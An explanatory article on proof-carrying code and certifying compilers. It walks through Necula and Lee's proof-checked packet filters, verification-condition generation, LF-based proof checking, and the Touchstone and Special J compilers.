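# Proof-carrying code, certifying compilers and translation validation: how untrusted producers can supply programs that are checked by machine

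## Untrusted producers, proofs and small checkers

Proof-carrying code lets a computer run a program from an untrusted source. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and a small checker on the recipient's machine verifies the proof before the program starts. Necula and Lee introduced the technique in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), applying it to packet filters, which are short programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. Certifying compilers and translation validation apply the same idea to compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. A simpler tool checks each result, so nobody has to assume that the large, complicated compiler is correct.

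Packet filters show why a system might run machine code from an untrusted source. An application may need only a few of the packets that reach a computer. If its filter runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, the kernel can drop the other packets immediately and avoid many slow switches between itself and the application. But code inside the kernel can overwrite anything there. The application's author is the code producer, a role that a company, a compiler or an AI system can also fill. The kernel is the code consumer, the host that accepts or rejects the program.

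One basis for that decision is the identity of the supplier. Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program, which proves that nobody has modified the code and identifies who signed it (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018). More exactly, the signature identifies whoever controlled the code at the time of signing (the US standards institute NIST, 2018). It doesn't show what the code does. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* calls the scheme weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people make errors or act maliciously. Criminals can also buy signing credentials, also known as certificates. In May 2026 Microsoft disrupted Fox Tempest, a service that had sold more than 1,000 of them, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft disrupts cybercrime service that abused software verification systems en masse*. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes one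 piece of signed malware that was offered through a fake download page for Microsoft Teams.

A host can instead ignore the supplier and confine the program. Software fault isolation does this by inserting run-time checks on the program's memory accesses and jumps, so that they cannot leave the program's own region. The checks slow every run. Analysing the code before it runs avoids this slowdown, but the host then needs an analyser sophisticated enough to handle optimised machine code, and a bug in the analyser becomes a security vulnerability in the host.

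Proof-carrying code still checks the program once, before it starts, but moves the analysis to the producer. The producer can spend hours on the analysis, use expensive tools or ask a person for help, and needs to do it only once, however many hosts run the program. If an access is too hard to prove safe, the producer can add a run-time check there, which makes the program's safety easier to prove. For the 1996 packet filters, the consumer's work took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

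### Finding a proof and checking one

Dividing the labour is useful because the two tasks differ so much in difficulty. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A short argument shows the same for memory safety. Suppose we add a forbidden write as the last step of a program that otherwise touches only permitted memory. The new program is unsafe if and only if the old one finishes, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program finishes. A host that analyses code for itself must therefore either let some unsafe programs through or reject some safe ones.

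Small programs already show the difficulty. Let *a* be an array of *n* cells with numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. The variable *x* starts at 0 and *y* starts at *n*:

```
while y > 0:
    read a[x]
    x = x + 1;  y = y - 1
```

The loop is safe if 0 ≤ *x* < *n* at every read, but it never compares *x* with *n*. An analyser that tracks a separate range for each variable finds that *x* never falls below 0 and *y* never exceeds *n*. It finds no upper limit for *x*, so it has to reject the program.

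Now suppose that the producer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the start of the loop. Here it is "*x* + *y* = *n* and *x* ≥ 0". Three pieces of school algebra confirm that the loop is safe:

- On entry, 0 + *n* = *n* and 0 ≥ 0, so the invariant holds at the start.
- At the read, *y* > 0 and *x* + *y* = *n*, so *x* < *n*. The invariant also gives *x* ≥ 0.
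- After the update, (*x* + 1) + (*y* − 1) = *x* + *y* = *n* and *x* + 1 ≥ 0, so the invariant holds again.

Together, these claims form the loop's verification condition, a logical formula that a tool computes from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rules. The consumer doesn't have to trust the producer's invariant. Declaring "*x* = 0" would fail the third test, and declaring "*x* ≥ 0", which is true but too weak, would fail the second.

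In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalised the difference between finding assertions about programs and checking them. Their analyser takes a program and returns an assertion about it, while their verifier takes a program and a candidate assertion and returns "true" or "don't know". Any analyser can be converted into an equally powerful verifier that runs the analyser and checks whether its assertion implies the candidate. A verifier can be converted into an equivalent analyser if there are finitely many possible assertions, because the analyser can try them all. They proved that no general method can do this for infinitely many assertions, even when the verifiers are well-behaved.

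But their verifier receives no proof, and a version of Rice's theorem applies to it too: for any interesting family of assertions about behaviour, a sound verifier must sometimes return "don't know" for a true one. An invariant alone is therefore not always enough, and a full proof supplies what is missing. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules, and it never searches for a step itself. Checking is mechanical and usually quick, but the designer has to choose the proof language carefully. Necula used a cut-down version of an existing language partly because checking proofs in the full one can take exponential time in the worst case.

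### What the consumer supplies and what it must trust

The consumer must publish a safety policy, which states exactly what a program may do, before anyone can prove that a program obeys it. Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with two words for each process, a tag and a data word. A process may install code that reads both words of its own entry. The code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may never write the tag or access any other entry. Policies can also protect things other than memory. For example, an operating system represents an open file as an integer, and a policy can forbid programs to add one to that integer to try to reach somebody else's file.

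The policy also places requirements on the host. In the table example, the kernel must pass the code a valid address for the right entry, and the producer's proof assumes that it does. If it doesn't, the proof no longer shows that the code is safe. Appel and Felten (2001) therefore treat whether the host meets its requirements as a separate problem.

The producer sends the program with a certificate, meaning any evidence of this kind that a machine can check. According to Necula's textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, the host must establish that the certificate stays within the agreed framework, concerns the policy the host enforces, and matches the code the host received. Certificates range from the type declarations in Java programs, through loop invariants, to complete logical proofs. A more detailed certificate allows a smaller checker but requires more work from the producer.

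The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In the system described in Necula and Lee's *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (1998), the trusted software consists of the proof checker and the program that computes the verification condition. The compiler and the automatic prover are far more complicated, but bugs in them cannot let an unsafe program through. Necula estimates that a naive implementation of the checking rules fits in a couple of pages of code.

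Two less obvious items also belong on the list. The policy's rules must be sound, since a false axiom would let a producer prove anything. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the processor, which must match the real one in every respect that affects safety. The 1996 model deliberately left out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts, because a complete description of the chip would have been too complex to trust. Leaving them out is sensible for memory safety, but a program that leaked a secret through its timing could still carry a valid proof.

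The program and its certificate need no protection in transit, because the consumer computes the verification condition afresh from the code it received and accepts only a proof of that formula. A program that has been tampered with is therefore accepted only if it still obeys the policy. If an attacker changes the loop above so that *x* grows by 2 on each pass, the loop runs off the end of any array with more than one cell, so no invariant can prove it safe and the check fails. If the attacker also makes *y* shrink by 2 and repairs the proof, *x* + *y* = *n* still holds on every pass, and the consumer accepts the program, which reads every second cell and never leaves the array.

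### Safety and correctness

The attacker's second loop is safe, but it is incorrect if the original was meant to read the whole array. A safety certificate shows that a program performs no forbidden action. It is not evidence that the program is correct, meaning that it does the job it was meant to do. For example, a packet filter with a valid safety proof can still discard packets its user needs. A signature would have exposed the attacker's change, so signatures and safety proofs complement each other.

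A proof is always of a formal statement, called its specification. A safety policy is a specification that the consumer writes once and applies to every program. Correctness is more demanding because each new task needs its own specification, which may not capture what people meant. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) uses the specification "print a prime number". If the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, both satisfy it, but the compiled program is useless to someone who needed the 7. A program that prints 8 violates the specification but can still satisfy a safety policy that only restricts memory access.

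### Three ways to trust compiled code

Leroy's example also shows a weakness in proofs about source code, because the machine runs the compiled version and compilers have bugs. Leroy compares three remedies, which differ in what somebody proves and when. In what follows, *S* is a source program and *C* is the machine code the compiler makes from it.

A *verified compiler* comes with a single proof that, for every source program *S*, if the compiler produces *C*, then *C* behaves as *S* does. The compiler may refuse a program, so one that refused every program would still count as verified. Leroy's CompCert, which compiles a large subset of the language C, is a practical example. Its users must trust the proof assistant (the software that checked the proof), the formal definitions of the source and machine languages, and the tools that turned the proved text into a working compiler. A host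 that receives machine code from a stranger cannot tell which compiler made it, so the host would have to obtain the source and run the verified compiler itself.

A *certifying compiler* outputs a program *C* together with evidence that *C* has a stated property, typically memory safety. Touchstone, which Necula and Lee described in a 1998 paper, was an early example. The consumer trusts its own policy and checker, and doesn't need to see the source or trust the compiler. But the evidence doesn't show whether *C* matches *S*, so a compiler that turned additions into subtractions could pass every check. Necula and Lee accept this limit, but report that in their experience the vast majority of compiler bugs produced unsafe code in at least one test program, where the check caught them.

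*Translation validation* compares *S* with *C* after each compilation and accepts *C* only if it shows that the two behave alike. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, so a sound validator rejects some good translations. When validation of an optimisation fails, the compiler can keep the unoptimised code. The consumer must trust the validator and the definitions of the two languages. The consumer also needs *S* and a reason to think it harmless, since a faithful translation preserves any dangerous behaviour. Leroy shows that proving the validator correct gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, even if the compiler is unproved.

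Whether it is less work to prove a compiler correct or to check its output depends on the compiler. Necula and Lee argued in 1998 for checking the output, because even a slight change to a compiler forces people to redo a proof about it, while most changes don't affect a checker of its output. Leroy's experience a decade later only partly supports their argument. He found validators that had been proved correct particularly effective for advanced optimisations, but he chose to prove the code of CompCert's simpler passes directly, and kept validation for a few auxiliary steps such as part of the assignment of variables to registers. He also notes that a verified compiler could in theory serve as a certifying one by attaching its own correctness proof to each program. The certificate would be huge, because it would contain the argument for every program the compiler could accept.

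## Packet filters shipped with safety proofs

Necula and Lee built their 1996 system for the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit workstation processor, and wrote the packet filters by hand in its assembly language. Assembly language does not protect against bad memory accesses, so the filters were a demanding test of the method. They also showed that the method does not require a safe source language or a particular compiler. The work won a Best Paper Award at OSDI '96, an operating systems conference.

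### The policy and the abstract machine

The kernel's designer writes the safety policy, which has three parts:

- The verification-condition generator computes the program's verification condition, a formula that Necula and Lee call the *safety predicate*.
- The axioms are the rules that a proof of this formula may use. They cover ordinary logic and the processor's 64-bit arithmetic.
- The precondition describes the state of the machine when the kernel calls the program, such as which register holds which address.

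A policy can add a postcondition, which must hold when the program returns. For example, Necula and Lee imagine a shared word in memory that acts as a lock. A program would have to acquire the lock before writing some data, and the postcondition would require it to release the lock before returning.

They derived the generator from an abstract machine, a simplified mathematical description of the Alpha with safety checks added. Its state consists of the registers, the memory and the position of the next instruction. Each instruction changes the state as it would on the real chip, except that a load from address *a* goes ahead only if readable(*a*) is true, and a store to *a* only if writable(*a*) is true. If a check fails, the machine has no next state and stops. A program is safe if and only if it never makes the machine stop in this way.

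The real Alpha performs no such checks and doesn't need them, because a proof that every check would succeed also shows that the chip and the abstract machine behave alike on that program. The precondition determines which addresses are readable and writable, so one abstract machine can serve many policies.

### A worked example

The example is the kernel table from the previous section, in which each process has a tag and a data word and may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The data word sits 8 bytes after the tag. The kernel puts the address of the caller's tag in register r0 and guarantees this precondition:

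- r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0
- readable(r0)
- readable(r0 ⊕ 8)
- sel(m, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)

Here m is the memory, and sel(m, *a*) is the word it holds at address *a*. The symbols ⊕ and ⊖ are addition and subtraction that wrap around at 2⁶⁴, as they do on the processor. The first line therefore means that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value. The last line means that the data word is writable if the tag is not zero. The precondition never makes the tag writable, and it gives no access to other entries.

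An application wants to add 1 to its data word whenever it has permission. Necula and Lee give it this program:

```
1      ADDQ r0, 8, r1     r1 = address of the data word
2      LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     r0 = data word
3      LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    r2 = tag
4      ADDQ r0, 1, r0     add 1 to the data
5      BEQ  r2, L1        if the tag is 0, skip the write
6      STQ  r0, 0(r1)     write the data back
7  L1: RET
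```

They made the program awkward on purpose. It loads and increments the data before checking the tag, which suits the Alpha's pipeline but is wasted work if the tag is zero. It also overwrites r0, so it has to find the tag by subtracting 8 from r1. Optimising compilers rearrange code in much the same way.

The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For each instruction it computes what must be true just beforehand if the rest of the run is to be safe. Let *Q* be the condition it has already computed for the following instruction. The rules are:

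- **Add**, `ADDQ s, k, d`: *Q*, with s ⊕ k in place of d.
- **Load**, `LDQ d, k(s)`: readable(s ⊕ k), and also *Q* with sel(m, s ⊕ k) in place of d.
- **Store**, `STQ s, k(d)`: writable(d ⊕ k), and also *Q* with upd(m, d ⊕ k, s) in place of m. The term upd(m, *a*, *v*) stands for the memory after a write of *v* to address *a*.
- **Branch**, `BEQ s, L`: if s = 0, the condition at L; if s ≠ 0, *Q*.
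- **Return**, `RET`: the postcondition, which in this example is just "true".

The substitutions account for what each instruction changes. After an addition, register d holds the sum, so anything that must be true of d afterwards must be true of the sum beforehand. Applied to the program, and with trivial parts such as "r2 = 0 ⇒ true" left out, the rules give:

| Line | Condition just before it |
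|---|---|
| 7 | true |
| 6 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 4 | the same, since r0 does not occur in it |
| 3 | readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 2 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 1 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

The safety predicate is the statement that, for every value of r0 and every memory m, the precondition implies the condition for line 1.

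The proof needs one fact about arithmetic, that r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0. This is less obvious than it looks. Wrap-around arithmetic always gives a result between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, so adding 8 and taking it away again restores the original number only if that number was in the range to begin with. The axiom therefore applies only to valid register values, and the first line of the precondition shows that r0 is one. The three parts of the condition then follow quickly:

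- readable(r0 ⊕ 8) is in the precondition.
- readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) is the same as readable(r0), which is also in the precondition.
- Suppose that sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0. Then sel(m, r0) ≠ 0, and the last line of the precondition gives writable(r0 ⊕ 8).

If the programmer deleted the branch on line 5, the generator would require writable(r0 ⊕ 8) whatever the tag was. The precondition doesn't imply that, so no proof would exist.

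### Why a proof guarantees safety

The safety theorem connects the safety predicate to what the program does. If the predicate can be proved from the axioms and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then at every point in the run the abstract machine either has reached a return instruction with the postcondition true or can take another step. It therefore never gets stuck on a failed safety check.

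In a 1997 paper, Necula proves a version of this theorem by following the run one instruction at a time and showing that the condition computed for the next instruction is always true. For a load, the condition includes readable(s ⊕ k), so the check passes and the machine moves on. The rest of the condition is *Q* with the loaded value in place of d. Register d now holds that value, so *Q* is true at the next instruction. The other instructions work similarly, and induction extends the result to the whole run. The argument doesn't show that the program finishes.

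### Checking proofs by checking types

A machine can only check a proof that has a precise format. Necula and Lee used the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language for describing logics. In LF, each formula *P* has a matching type, pf *P*, whose members are the proofs of *P*. Each inference rule becomes a constant that builds a bigger proof out of smaller ones. Two of the rules in Necula's 1997 paper look like this in simplified notation:

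```
and_i  :  pf P → pf R → pf (P and R)
impl_i :  (pf P → pf R) → pf (P implies R)
```

The constant `and_i` takes a proof of *P* and a proof of *R* and returns a proof of "*P* and *R*". The constant `impl_i` takes a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *R*. In the table example, the function's input is a proof that the tag is not zero, and its output is a proof that the data word is writable. The input exists only inside the function, so a producer cannot use the assumption elsewhere in the proof.

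Checking a proof is then the same task as checking the types in a program. If a producer supplies a proof of readable(r0) where a rule needs a proof of writable(r0 ⊕ 8), the types don't match and the checker rejects the binary, just as a compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that expects a number. Necula also proved that the LF objects of type pf *P*, once in a standard form, correspond one to one with the proofs of *P*, so an object with the right type is always a proof of *P*.

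The type checker that Necula and Lee wrote was about five pages of C, and it validated the proof for the table example in 1.4 milliseconds. They considered the algorithm simple enough that programmers who distrusted their version could write their own. The checker is also independent of the policy, so Necula used the same one for the two applications in his 1997 paper and changed only the list of rules.

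### Four filters

Necula and Lee adopted the safety rules of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a widely used system in which the kernel interprets filters written in a restricted language. Under their 1996 policy, a filter may read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and branch only forwards. It therefore never repeats an instruction and always finishes. Linux has a later descendant of BPF, eBPF, which relies on a verifier inside the kernel, as Jia, Qin and colleagues explain in *Rex*.

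The precondition gives the filter the packet's address and length, and the address of the scratch memory. It guarantees that the packet is at least 64 bytes long, the minimum for Ethernet, so the filter can read any field in the first 64 bytes without checking the length. It also guarantees that the packet and the scratch memory don't overlap. Otherwise a proof would have to account for writes to the scratch memory that might change the packet.

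The precondition allows the filter to read any eight-byte word whose offset is a multiple of eight and less than the packet's length. In a 65-byte packet, this includes the word at offset 64, whose last seven bytes lie beyond the end of the packet. The kernel has to make sure that reading them is harmless.

The four filters do progressively more selective work, and the cost of checking them grew roughly with their length:

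| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Binary (bytes) | Validation (ms) | Memory for validation (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

Each packet filter's binary contained the machine code, a safety proof about three times larger than the code, and a symbol table for reconstructing the proof. Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help.

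Filter 4 shows the kind of hand optimisation that the proofs had to cover. The position of the port number depends on the length of the IP header before it. Because the Alpha loads eight bytes at a time, Necula and Lee took the word at offset 8, shifted it right by 46 bits, applied a bitwise AND with 60, and added 16. This gives the same offset as the more obvious method of taking the byte at offset 14, keeping its lowest four bits, multiplying by 4 and adding 16, but it uses fewer operations. The offset can be as high as 76, past the guaranteed 64 bytes, so a provable filter must first rule out a read beyond the end of the packet.

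### Speed and break-even

Necula and Lee compared the filters with three alternatives on a 175 MHz Alpha, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The first was BPF's interpreter. The second was software fault isolation, which they applied by inserting run-time checks into the same assembly code. The third was Modula-3, a safe programming language that the experimental operating system SPIN used for kernel extensions.

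The filters with proofs ran fastest in every case, but they started with a handicap, because the kernel has to validate the proof before the first packet. The break-even point is the number of packets after which the time saved in running the filter has repaid the time spent on validation. For Filter 4, validation took 1,710 microseconds. Dividing this by the break-even point gives the approximate saving on each packet:

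| Alternative | Speed advantage of filters with proofs | Break-even for Filter 4 (packets) | Implied saving per packet (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Packet Filter | about 10 times | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| Modula-3 | about 2 times | 10,500 | 0.16 |
| Software fault isolation | about 25% | 28,000 | 0.06 |

The Carnegie Mellon network carried about 1,000 packets a second. At that rate, Filter 4 would have made up for its validation time in just over a second compared with BPF, and in 28 seconds compared with software fault isolation. But it saved only about 1.4 milliseconds of processor time per second, or 0.14%, compared with BPF, and less than 0.01% compared with software fault isolation. The method would matter more on a machine with many filters or much heavier traffic.

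Only the comparison with software fault isolation comes close to measuring the slowdown from run-time checks alone, because the code was otherwise the same. The filters with proofs ran faster than BPF filters partly because they were native code, while BPF filters were interpreted. Necula and Lee note that a kernel could compile BPF filters instead, but this would slow startup and add complexity. The Modula-3 compiler kept some bounds checks because the language could not express that every packet has at least 64 bytes.

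Even the comparison with software fault isolation was not quite equal, because Necula and Lee let the filters with inserted checks read the whole 2,048-byte block of memory that held the packet, whatever the packet's length. This reduced the overhead of the checks. They also produced proofs that these filters were safe under the looser rule, and the proofs were about as large and as quick to validate as those for the other filters. A host could therefore use run-time checks and still rely on the same proof checker to confirm that they were in the right places.

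### Generating the proofs

For Necula and Lee, the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs. They described their theorem prover as "admittedly a toy". When it could not complete a proof, the programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic, such as that *x* > 0 implies *x* ≥ 0. The prover kept these facts for later proofs, and by the time they published, it handled most practical filters without help. But the producer can use such a fact only if the consumer's policy also allows it in proofs. In 1997 Necula admitted that he had chosen the axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose, and warned that widespread use would require every host to adopt the same logic.

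Proofs can also become very large. The branch rule puts the condition for each path into the formula, so when two paths rejoin, everything after that point appears twice. A run of 20 such branches could produce about a million copies. Necula and Lee had not run into this problem. They suspected this was because they wrote their programs by hand, and people tend to avoid long runs of branches because they are hard to follow.

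The filters contained no loops, so the prover didn't need to find loop invariants, which was its hardest task. In a separate experiment, Necula and Lee wrote a routine that computes the checksum of an IP header, with 39 instructions, 8 of them in the main loop. It ran twice as fast as the C version in the workstation's kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to validate. But their system couldn't find the loop invariants, so they wrote them by hand.

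### Loops in the 1997 paper

The backward rules fail on a loop because the condition at the top depends on the condition at the bottom, which depends on the top again. In his 1997 paper, Necula breaks this circle with invariants that the producer supplies. His system requires one at every instruction targeted by a backward jump. When the generator, working backwards, reaches an invariant *I*, it uses *I* as the condition at that point instead of the one it has computed. It then adds to the formula a separate requirement that *I* imply the condition for the next instruction, for all values of the registers and memory.

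The invariants cut the program into pieces without loops, each of which starts from an invariant or the precondition. One pass over the code is enough. For the array loop in the previous section, these rules produce the same three pieces of algebra. Invariants can also help in code without loops, because an invariant placed where two paths rejoin keeps the formula from doubling in size.

Necula tested the method on a function that adds up the numbers in a list whose elements are integers or pairs of integers. He wrote the function in assembly language as an extension to a program in ML, a high-level language whose type system prevents bad memory accesses. Here the policy's axioms describe how the ML compiler lays out its data. Under one axiom, a nonzero register that holds a list points to two readable words, the first containing an element and the second containing the rest of the list.

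The loop invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds the running total, an integer. On entry, the precondition guarantees the list, and the total starts at 0. If the list is not empty, the axiom shows that both words are safe to read and that the second is again a list, so the invariant still holds after the program moves on to the rest of the list. When the list runs out, the invariant shows that the result is an integer, which is all the postcondition requires.

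The generator can treat other hints from the producer the same way it treats invariants. The Alpha calls functions through an address in a register, so it may not be clear from the code alone which function is being called. In a patent on the method, *Safe to execute verification of software*, the producer names the function in an annotation. The generator assumes the annotation is correct, but adds to the formula the requirement that the register contain that function's address.

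In the list example, the invariant records only the types of the values the loop uses, and simple rules were enough to find it. For other policies, Necula considered finding invariants a very difficult problem and the main reason proofs are hard to produce. He doubted that proving finished programs safe would scale to realistic sizes, and thought it more promising for a compiler to produce the proof along with the code.

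## Compilers that emit a proof with each program

A compiler is well placed to supply proofs because it already does much of the reasoning they require. For example, before it deletes a run-time check, it must establish that the check would always succeed. An ordinary compiler then discards this reasoning. In 1998 Necula and Lee built Touchstone, a certifying compiler that keeps enough of it for an automatic prover to complete the proof. Touchstone translates a type-safe subset of C into optimised assembly code for the DEC Alpha, and nobody has to write a proof or a loop invariant by hand.

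A type-safe program uses each value only in the ways its type allows, so it never treats an ordinary integer as an address. C does not guarantee type safety, so Touchstone's version of C leaves out casts, pointer arithmetic and manual release of memory. Each array carries its length, and the language requires a bounds check on every access. The prototype also lacked floating-point numbers, function pointers, and linked lists and other recursive data structures. Necula and Lee expected only function pointers to be difficult to add.

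### From source code to checked proof

Touchstone works in four stages:

1. The compiler produces assembly code, a type specification for each function and an invariant for each loop.
2. The verification-condition generator turns each function into a formula that has a proof only if the function is safe.
3. The prover searches for a proof of the formula.
4. The proof checker checks the proof.

As with the packet filters, a host has to trust only the generator, the proof checker and the rules that proofs may use. Necula and Lee took the generator and the checker unchanged from their system for proof-carrying code. If the prover fails, the developer gets a report of the possible violation instead of a proof.

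The generator checks the type specifications as well as the invariants. It assumes a function's precondition while analysing its body, but requires every caller to establish that precondition before the call.

### Summing an array

Necula and Lee illustrate the method with a function that adds up an array of integers. Its core is:

```
s = 0;
for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++)
    s += a[i];
return s;
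```

The language requires a check that 0 ≤ i < length(a) before each read. Touchstone determines that the check is unnecessary and produces the code below. Register a0 holds the address of the array and a1 holds its length.

```
1       mov    zero, v0       s = 0
2       mov    zero, t0       i = 0
3   L1: INVARIANT             v0 is an integer and t0 ≥ 0;
                              the loop changes only t0, t1, v0
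4       subl   t0, a1, t1     t1 = i − length
5       bge    t1, L2         if t1 ≥ 0, leave the loop
6       s4addl t0, a0, t1     t1 = a0 + 4i, the element's address
7       addl   t0, 1, t0      i = i + 1
8       ldl    t1, 0(t1)      t1 = the element
9       addl   t1, v0, v0     add the element to s
10      br     L1
11  L2: ret
```

In a single pass, register t1 holds a difference, then an address, then an element of the array. A checker that gave each register one fixed type would reject this code, although it is safe. The generator avoids this by tracking what each register contains at each point.

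The type specification has a precondition, that a0 is the address of an array of a1 integers and a1 ≥ 1, and a postcondition, that v0 is an integer on return. Given the precondition, the verification condition requires the following, where saferd(*x*) means that address *x* is safe to read and sel(m, *x*) is the word stored there:

- On entry to the loop, 0 is an integer and 0 ≥ 0.
- Whenever the invariant holds and t0 − a1 ≥ 0, v0 is an integer.
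- Whenever the invariant holds and t0 − a1 < 0, three things are true: saferd(a0 + 4 × t0), t0 + 1 ≥ 0, and v0 + sel(m, a0 + 4 × t0) is an integer.

The proof uses two rules about arrays. If *e* is the address of an array of *n* four-byte elements and 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, then *e* + 4*i* is safe to read, and the word there has the array's element type. Here the invariant gives t0 ≥ 0, and the branch on line 5 gives t0 < a1, so the read is safe and returns an integer. Adding that integer to v0 gives another integer, and the rest of the proof is immediate.

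Suppose a compiler bug turned the branch on line 5 into "leave the loop if t1 > 0". The loop would run one extra time and read the word just past the end of the array. The prover would then have only the fact that t0 ≤ a1, which isn't enough for the array rule, so it would find no proof.

### Why the prover rarely gets stuck

In 1997 Necula considered invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs. They are much easier to find for type safety, because the source program already declares the type of every variable. Once Touchstone has assigned variables to registers, it turns those declarations into statements about the registers.

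The compiler finds the other half of the invariant, t0 ≥ 0, by searching for variables that move in only one direction during a loop. Since i starts at 0 and each pass adds 1 to it, the compiler can state that i never falls below 0. The loop's test supplies the upper limit.

Automatic provers often need human help. Necula and Lee argue that theirs does not, because the compiler removes an array bounds check only after proving that the check is unnecessary, and each formula about an array access restates arithmetic from that proof. The prover therefore only has to handle arithmetic as well as the compiler does, and provers usually handle it much better.

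Touchstone compiles one function at a time, which limits what it can prove. For example, if a function takes an array and an index and returns the corresponding element, nothing guarantees that the index is in range. The programmer can add a one-line precondition requiring it to be. Touchstone then assumes the precondition inside the function and checks it at each call, where there is often enough information to remove the check.

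### Speed and cost

Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight programs: three image filters, a sorting routine, a linear-programming solver, a text search, a decompression routine and a string copy. On average, the compiled programs ran about 10% faster than with gcc, the free GNU compiler, and about 12% slower than with cc, the Alpha manufacturer's compiler. Touchstone was at a disadvantage because gcc and cc had all their optimisations switched on and added no bounds checks.

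The compiler removed every bounds check from six of the eight programs, three of which needed hand-written preconditions. The text search and the decompression routine kept some checks because they compute array positions from the contents of other data structures, and proving those positions valid would require facts about the whole program. The benchmarks were small, and Necula and Lee favoured programs in which removing bounds checks could make a large difference, so the averages may not apply to other software.

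The loop invariants and other annotations added 30% to the size of the machine code. The proofs were 2.5 times as large as the code, roughly the same ratio as for hand-written assembly programs. Compilation took 72% of the total time and proving took 22%. The host runs the generator and the proof checker, which took about 3% each, or together about a twelfth of the compilation time.

### Checking the output instead of the compiler

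To remove bounds checks, Touchstone searches for variables that only increase or only decrease, applies a decision procedure for linear arithmetic and rewrites the program. Verifying this part of the compiler would require proving that the implementation of each step is correct for every possible program. The certifier only has to confirm, for one program, that facts such as t0 ≥ 0 and t0 < a1 hold where the code reads the array, regardless of how the compiler found them.

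Checking each compiled program is easier than verifying the compiler, partly because less is checked. Necula and Lee chose not to test whether the source and the output are equivalent, to keep the checking simple. But they maintain that their approach would still be easier than verifying a compiler even if the compiler's proof covered only the type safety of its output. Their approach does require repeating the check for every compilation, and a bug in the compiler stays hidden until some program triggers it.

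Using the certifier as a testing tool helped them write the optimising compiler in three person-months. A compiler that puts a value in the wrong register can produce a program that fails only occasionally, and many instructions after the mistake. The certifier finds such an error without running the program. In the array example, if the compiler had reused a0 inside the loop, the generator would have detected a change to a register missing from the list on line 3.

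Necula and Lee also noticed that assigning registers and reordering instructions changed only the variable names in the verification condition. They could therefore test these two steps by comparing the conditions from before and after. They suspected that this would work for any compiler, but had not proved it.

During development the certifier caught many errors and is known to have missed only one. This is encouraging, but the count includes only known errors, and a mistake that preserves type safety is the kind that might go unnoticed. If Touchstone started i at 1 instead of 0, for example, the invariant t0 ≥ 0 would still hold, and the program would skip the first element without violating type safety.

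### Special J

Lee and Necula next applied the method to Java, a full commercial language. *A certifying compiler for Java* (Colby, Lee and colleagues, 2000) presents Special J, which the two built with colleagues at Cedilla Systems in Pittsburgh. Java programs usually travel as bytecode, a compact intermediate language that the receiving machine checks and then translates into machine code. The host has to trust this translator, because a bug in it can open a security hole. Special J instead translates the bytecode on the producer's side and sends Intel x86 machine code with a proof that the code respects Java's typing rules.

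In *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) describe a system in which the producer's tool puts the proof in an extra section of an ordinary object file. Existing tools ignore that section and can load and link the file as usual. To verify the program, a host runs a thin layer of C software that computes the verification condition, checks the proof, installs the code, and discards the proof and annotations. They had in mind small embedded systems, which lack the memory to run a large verifier.

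They designed a demonstration around a small graphics program in three versions: bytecode, which was safe but slow; machine code from a C compiler, fast but unsafe; and the output of Special J, meant to be both fast and safe. They also tampered with the certified version in various ways to show that the host would reject it. At that point Special J handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but not threads or loading new classes while a program runs. It didn't yet remove bounds checks, though Touchstone had done so two years earlier.

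Appel and Wang (2002), in *JVM TCB*, give the size of each component:

| Component | Lines of code | Must the host trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 33,000 | no |
| Prover | 9,000 | no |
| Verification-condition generator | 23,000 | yes |
| Rules of the safety policy | 700 | yes |
| Proof checker | 1,400 | yes |

The proof checker was still small, but the generator was more than sixteen times its size. The trusted part later turned out to contain errors. Appel and Wang guessed that the compiled programs ran at a speed between those of Kaffe, a free Java system with a simple compiler, and BulletTrain, a commercial one with an optimising compiler.

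### Making the proofs smaller

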